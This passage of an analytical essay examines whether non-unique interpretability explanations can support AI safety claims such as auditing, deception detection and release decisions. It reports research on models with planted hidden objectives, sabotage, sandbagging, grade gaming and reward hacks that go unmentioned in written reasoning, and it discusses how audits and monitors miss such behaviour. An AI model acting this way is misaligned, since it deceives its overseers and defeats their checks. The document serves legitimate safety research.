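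*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* goes further and claims that no such preference can select a unique explanation in this example. This is too strong, because a preference for circuits that leave nothing out also treats the nodes alike, yet it selects the circuit with both. Success on new data selects the same circuit if the new data include cases where each node is forced to 1. The example therefore counts against relying on simplicity, but not against explanatory virtues in general.

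Exact mirror images are probably rare in trained networks, so one explanation will usually be simpler than the others by a given measure. But being simpler by a single connection is a poor reason to believe an explanation.

### A logic of inference from neuroscience

Hu and colleagues propose a set of principles for deciding what each kind of evidence can establish about a mechanism. They base it on mistakes and advances in neuroscience:

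- Whether neurons, features or circuits are the right units for explaining a behaviour is itself a hypothesis to test.
- A network may contain information that it doesn't use.
- Showing that a component affects the output does not show what the component computes.
- Knowing what each component computes does not show how the components depend on one another.
- The most stable part of a mechanism may be at a different level from the parts that researchers found first.

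They add that every one of these inferences depends on how researchers take their measurements.

Their example for the fourth principle is an experiment on mice by Li and colleagues (2016). While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. Each side might maintain this activity by itself, both might hold copies of it, or each might depend on the other. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered quickly. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. If each side could restore its own activity, both should have recovered in the second case too. The results suggest that the two sides are partly redundant and that one can restore the other.

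Neither test alone would have been enough. Researchers who find several circuits for one behaviour could similarly predict the results for each possible arrangement, then disable the circuits separately and then together.

The fifth principle suggests a compromise between realism and pluralism. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a model's algorithm stayed fairly constant during training and across model sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. A researcher could then be a realist about the algorithm without expecting a unique list of components. The proposal is a guide to reasoning, and Hu and colleagues have not tested whether following it leads to better explanations.

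### What would change each side's mind?

Realists and pragmatists can agree that different people need different explanations. They disagree about whether accumulating evidence will favor one explanation for a single question at a single level of detail. Realists would have a stronger case if methods with very different assumptions found the same mechanism in a large network, and that mechanism correctly predicted the results of interventions none of the methods had used. Their case would be weaker if two mechanisms that could not be translated into each other kept predicting the same results for every intervention researchers could devise, with the interventions defined independently of either mechanism.

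Pragmatists and realists also disagree about whether an explanation can be reliably useful without matching the network's internal steps. Researchers could take many circuits that predict a behaviour equally well, measure how closely each matches the network's internal steps, and test them all on new kinds of input. If the closer matches predicted better, pragmatists would have a practical reason to look for the true mechanism. Otherwise, realists would have to rely more on scientific curiosity to justify the search.

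Bordt and colleagues doubt that general-purpose explanations can replace specific measurements. They would measure a model's fairness directly, for instance, instead of inferring it from attributions. The best evidence against their view would be explanations that regularly reveal problems nobody had thought to measure. In one small example, Gao and colleagues used their bracket-counting circuit to predict a mistake that the model then made.

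## What can underdetermined explanations support in AI safety?

AI safety researchers hope to use explanations to find objectives that a model has learned but does not disclose, to detect when a model is being deceptive, and to judge whether a model is safe to release. Each use requires a different claim about the model, and some of these claims are much better supported than others when several explanations fit the same evidence.

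An auditor looking for a hidden objective mainly needs a lead. Suppose an internal feature suggests that a medical model favours one manufacturer's drugs. The feature may be only one of many ways to divide up the activations, but the auditor can ask the model about competing drugs and count its recommendations. If the counts show that the model favours that manufacturer, they are evidence of the preference even if the explanation that led to the test was wrong.

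Detecting deception requires more evidence, because a lie and an honest mistake can be the same sentence. The auditor has to show that an internal signal represents what the model takes to be true, rather than something that usually coincides with it, such as what most people believe. Without evidence against those other readings, the claim that the model is being deceptive is unsupported.

A decision to release a model often depends on a claim that something is absent, such as a dangerous objective. Non-uniqueness weakens this kind of claim the most, because an explanation that contains no dangerous objective is weak evidence that the model has none if another explanation fits equally well and does contain one.

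### When every explanation agrees

Every solution of the earlier equation x₁ + x₂ = 2 also satisfies 3·x₁ + 3·x₂ = 6, so we can know the value of 3·x₁ + 3·x₂ without knowing x₁ or x₂. Similarly, as a working rule, a conclusion is safe to use when every explanation that fits the evidence implies it.

Here is an invented example. A coding model sometimes deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. In all the prompts that researchers used to study this, there was a deadline and nobody was going to review the work. Three invented circuits fit the model's behaviour on these prompts perfectly:

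- In circuit 1, attention head H detects the failing test, and this alone triggers the deletion.
- In circuit 2, the deletion requires both the signal from H and a deadline.
- In circuit 3, it requires both the signal from H and the absence of a reviewer.

| Conclusion | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 | Circuit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off H stops the deletions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removing the deadline stops them | No | Yes | No |
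| Adding a reviewer stops them | No | No | Yes |

Under the rule, an engineer can use the first conclusion but not the other two. The disagreements are also useful because they show what to test next. When the researchers remove the deadline, any result will rule out at least one circuit.

The rule covers every explanation that fits, but researchers have only the ones they found. A fourth circuit might contain a backup for H, like the backup heads in GPT-2. The three circuits might also agree because the same method, with its built-in biases, produced them all. The engineer should therefore switch off H and count the deletions before relying on the fix.

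*Position* points to econometrics as a field that handles this well. Economists who make causal claims have to state the assumptions those claims depend on. They still disagree, but critics can challenge specific assumptions. Interpretability researchers could similarly report which of their conclusions hold across all the circuits they found, and how hard they looked for other circuits.

### Presence and absence

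Showing that a mechanism exists takes less evidence than showing that it doesn't. Suppose switching on one component makes a model lie about its instructions, and switching it off stops the lying. Then the model contains something that can produce lies, whatever else it contains and however we label its parts.

A claim that a mechanism is absent covers the whole network and every input it might receive. A search can miss a mechanism that lies outside the components it examined, stays dormant until something else fails, or responds only to inputs nobody tried. Circuit searches are also designed to leave components out, so a component's absence from a circuit shows only that the circuit worked without it on the test prompts.

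The same applies to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose features can change with the random seed. *Position* cites a finding by Leask and colleagues (2025) that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. An auditor who found no deception feature in the smaller SAE could not conclude that the model had none.

A claim that a model lacks some mechanism is more credible when the same search has a good record of finding that mechanism in models known to contain it. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and uses a search that never raises a false alarm. If the search detects 90 per cent of such objectives and finds nothing in this model, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. If it detects only 30 per cent of them, the chance is still about 7 per cent. Researchers have tried to measure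 this detection rate.

### Looking for planted objectives

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective or behaviour, and another group tries to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways the designers did not intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

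Human teams can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but the AI agents in Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* can play a game repeatedly. A single agent solved the same game in 13 per cent of attempts, and tended to stick to its early hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the model's training data were key to winning. But the researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so the results may not be typical.

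AuditBench is broader, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58 per cent. It used a second model to write many varied passages for the audited model to continue, and did not look inside the audited model.

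Whether the internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the audited models. On the easiest group of models, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On the models trained most effectively not to confess, the tools lowered it by nearly four percentage points.

A lead can be useful without a unique explanation behind it. In one test, a model expressed scepticism of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in only one of 16 runs using conversation alone, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes each. The SAE showed features related to AI governance and criticism of governments, so the agent kept asking about AI policy until the bias appeared. The agent could use this lead without anyone establishing that these features were the right way to decompose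 the activations.

Another tool pushed the models' activations in a direction associated with honest answers. It gave false leads because it often produced confessions to faults the models did not have. The agent's success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. A confession obtained this way may reveal a hidden behaviour, or it may only show that the intervention produces confessions.

Every AuditBench model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often the agent would flag a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include harmless models. Its auditors were looking for models that concealed their abilities, and they initially classified only one of five models correctly and flagged all three harmless ones.

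Detection rates from planted behaviours may not carry over to real ones either. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined test models in which a behaviour had been planted in different ways. One tool they studied, the logit lens, translates a middle layer's activations directly into words. Across 19 small models, it recovered the behaviour better from those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Testing the tool on models that have lost much of this knowledge could therefore make it look worse than it is.

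The error can also be in the opposite direction, because some training methods left conspicuous traces of the planted behaviour in the activations, which would make it unrealistically easy to find. To turn a clean result into a probability, as in the calculation above, an auditor has to guess which kind of test model most resembles the model under review.

### From an audit to a release decision

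AI companies already make safety arguments that depend on a model lacking some property. For example, Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) claims that the company's models lack consistent dangerous goals. For this claim, the report considers an alignment audit, monitoring and trials on deliberately misaligned models, and whether deception could significantly distort the assessment.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested how much such an audit can support. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. They added two harmless versions and ran a light version of the company's usual audit, in which an automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who did not know which models were which then correctly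 identified all five within a two-hour limit.

The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but it didn't show in the averages because all five models, including the harmless ones, misbehaved in minor ways. The researcher found this evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning behaviour.

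Treutlein and colleagues conclude that their audit would detect a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage the company. This is a narrower claim than that a model has no dangerous goals, and they say future work should test concealed sabotage. Their evidence was behavioural, so the experiment does not show whether looking inside the models would have helped.

Audits can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation in 1,000, and auditors always recognise it. The chance that 2,100 independent conversations contain no example is 0.999²¹⁰⁰, or about 12 per cent. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance is 81 per cent. Longer audits help only if they include the kinds of situation in which the behaviour occurs.

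Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), a similar assessment of a more recent model, has a separate section for the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss-of-control risks. This is close to what *Position* asks of interpretability papers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. A few clear cases are enough to establish that the model tried to game its grading, but the claim about sabotage is limited to the situations Google tested.

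Explanations also matter after something has gone wrong. In a 2026 study of transcripts in which models misbehaved, researchers at Anthropic note that a model that didn't notice a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognised it and went ahead. The same action can fit both accounts. To choose between them, the researchers consider the model's alternatives, its written reasoning, and how its behaviour changed in similar runs. If this evidence doesn't show which account is right, the agreement rule still allows any safeguard that makes sense on both, such as blocking the action.

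### When a penalty reached the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering. The Anthropic researchers are cautious about treating this text as an explanation because it may not be faithful to how the model reached its answer. An accident at Google shows how the text can improve while the model's behaviour gets worse.

In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for reward hacking also affected the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's report. During training, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

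The number of hacks that the model openly discussed fell by only about 10 per cent, much less than the 61 per cent drop in hacking terms. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and, after the 26 per cent rise, 126 at the end. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the first group and 80 of the second. The rest of the drop in hacking terms must have another source. Perhaps the model wrote less about each hack, or less about hacks that it considered and rejected.

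In a comparable run after Google fixed the problem, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Dragan and Popa use the incident to illustrate why Google does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

Someone who saw only the reasoning could not tell whether the decline meant that the model was hacking less or that it was hacking as much and mentioning it less. Google could tell because it also examined the solutions. Reasoning that described a hack remained good evidence of hacking throughout training, but a lack of any mention of hacking became weaker evidence of good behaviour. This was because the model left about one in nine hacks unmentioned at the start of training and more than one in three at the end.

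### A reporter trained on human answers

Researchers could try to train a model to report what it knows, instead of relying on whatever it happens to write. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this is hard even if all of the model's knowledge is in its activations.

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system includes a predictor, which forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Some actions would tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond after a thief has taken it. To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The training examples are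 situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

At least two reporters would do perfectly on these examples. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video.

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
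| A thief takes it in plain view | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video convincingly | "No" | "Yes" |

The training examples cover only the first two rows, so both reporters have the same loss. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which one training would produce. If the people who label the examples ever make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces the mistake.

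This underspecification is especially hard to resolve, because the queries that separate these reporters are ones like the third row, where people cannot supply reliable answers. The agreement rule doesn't help much either, because the reporters give the same answers in situations a person could have judged unaided and differ where a report would be most valuable.

The alternative is a regulariser that favours the direct translator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses one candidate, which rewards reporters whose answers vary more, for example when the predictor's internal state changes. The human simulator uses only the actions and the video, so its answers don't depend on most of that state.

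But another dishonest reporter can satisfy this regulariser by drawing random numbers from the internal state. Suppose a person who watched the video would be 70 per cent sure that the diamond was safe. This reporter outputs "yes" in about 70 per cent of such cases, selected using details of the state that have nothing to do with the diamond. People are nearly certain about the training examples, so the reporter almost always gives the right answer on them. It can also be simpler and faster than the direct translator, in which case a preference for simple reporters would not remove it.

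An intervention could in principle distinguish the two reporters. If researchers changed the predictor's representation of tampering but left the predicted video alone, the direct translator would change its answer and the human simulator would not. But finding that representation requires a trustworthy map between the predictor's activations and human concepts, and with such a map researchers could read off the answer without a reporter.

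Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they find a plausible counterexample. Their argument shows that good performance on questions people can answer is not enough to trust a reporter on questions they can't. It does not show that ordinary training would usually produce a human simulator.

### How much should safety depend on interpretability?

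In 2025, two prominent advocates of interpretability research published different views of what it could deliver. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the goal to a brain scan in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted a check-up that would reveal most of a model's problems, including tendencies to deceive, and hoped interpretability could do this reliably by 2027.

In a post titled *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued for using interpretability as one layer of protection among several. He argued this partly because researchers who look inside a model and find no deception cannot be sure they haven't missed it. He did not think testing models from the outside would be highly reliable either.

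Much of the disagreement is about whether a scan can show that a model has no problems. A scan that finds many problems would be valuable even if its explanations were not unique, because auditors could confirm each finding separately. But showing that a model is safe requires ruling out every explanation in which it is dangerous, and Nanda's objection applies mainly to this use of scans.

The auditing experiments so far support Nanda's side of the argument. The best tool in AuditBench, which was not an interpretability tool, missed 42 per cent of the time. However, the investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often made poor use of their tools' output. One model's hidden behaviour was writing code that passes only the given tests. An SAE identified features for competitive programming problems, which were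 a clue to this behaviour, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed it. More capable agents might get more from the same tools.

Later in 2025, Nanda's team moved towards what it called pragmatic interpretability, which judges methods by how well they do on tasks that stand in for real safety problems. Barez and colleagues distinguish this line of research from "ambitious" interpretability, which aims for a complete understanding of a model's mechanisms. They also list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one risk of interpretability. Researchers taking the pragmatic approach can improve a score on a test task without a unique explanation, but they still have to ask whether the task resembles the real safety problem.

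### Judging an explanation by its guarantee

The study of networks that combine rearrangements compared rival explanations by using each to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. Gross and colleagues (2024) had developed this approach on small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Running a network on every possible input also proves a minimum accuracy, but a good explanation allows a shorter proof.

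For example, suppose a network receives six digits and has to output the largest. There are a million possible inputs. Suppose also that the network gives each digit d a weight proportional to exp(5·d), computes the weighted average of the digits, and rounds it to the nearest whole number. A digit that is g below the largest can pull the average down by at most

g · exp(−5·g)

For whole numbers g of 1 or more, this is never greater than exp(−5), or about 0.007, so the five other digits together can lower the average by at most 0.034. Since that is less than 0.5, rounding always gives the right answer, and a few lines of arithmetic cover all million inputs. A vaguer explanation, such as "larger digits get more weight", would not be enough, because the weights might be almost equal and the output close to an ordinary average.

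Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers on tasks of this kind and tried 102 ways of constructing a proof. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

If a proof is valid, it doesn't matter whether the explanation behind it was unique. If one explanation leads to a proof that a network is at least 90 per cent accurate and another leads to a proof that it is at least 95 per cent accurate, both bounds are true, and the user can rely on the higher one. A proof can also show that something never happens, for example that no input in a given range produces a certain output, which no number of successful tests can do.

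The method is hard to apply to larger models because a trained network never matches an explanation exactly, and a proof has to allow for the worst case of every small deviation. Gross and colleagues found that these allowances compound and identified this as a key obstacle.

A bound on average accuracy also doesn't show which inputs the model gets wrong, so a model guaranteed to be 95 per cent accurate could still fail in exactly the situations where failure is dangerous. Proving that a model never deceives anyone would require a formal definition of deception, including what it means for the model to take something to be true. Researchers would then have to say which activations represent what the model takes to be true, the same choice that was left open in the example of the vault's reporter.
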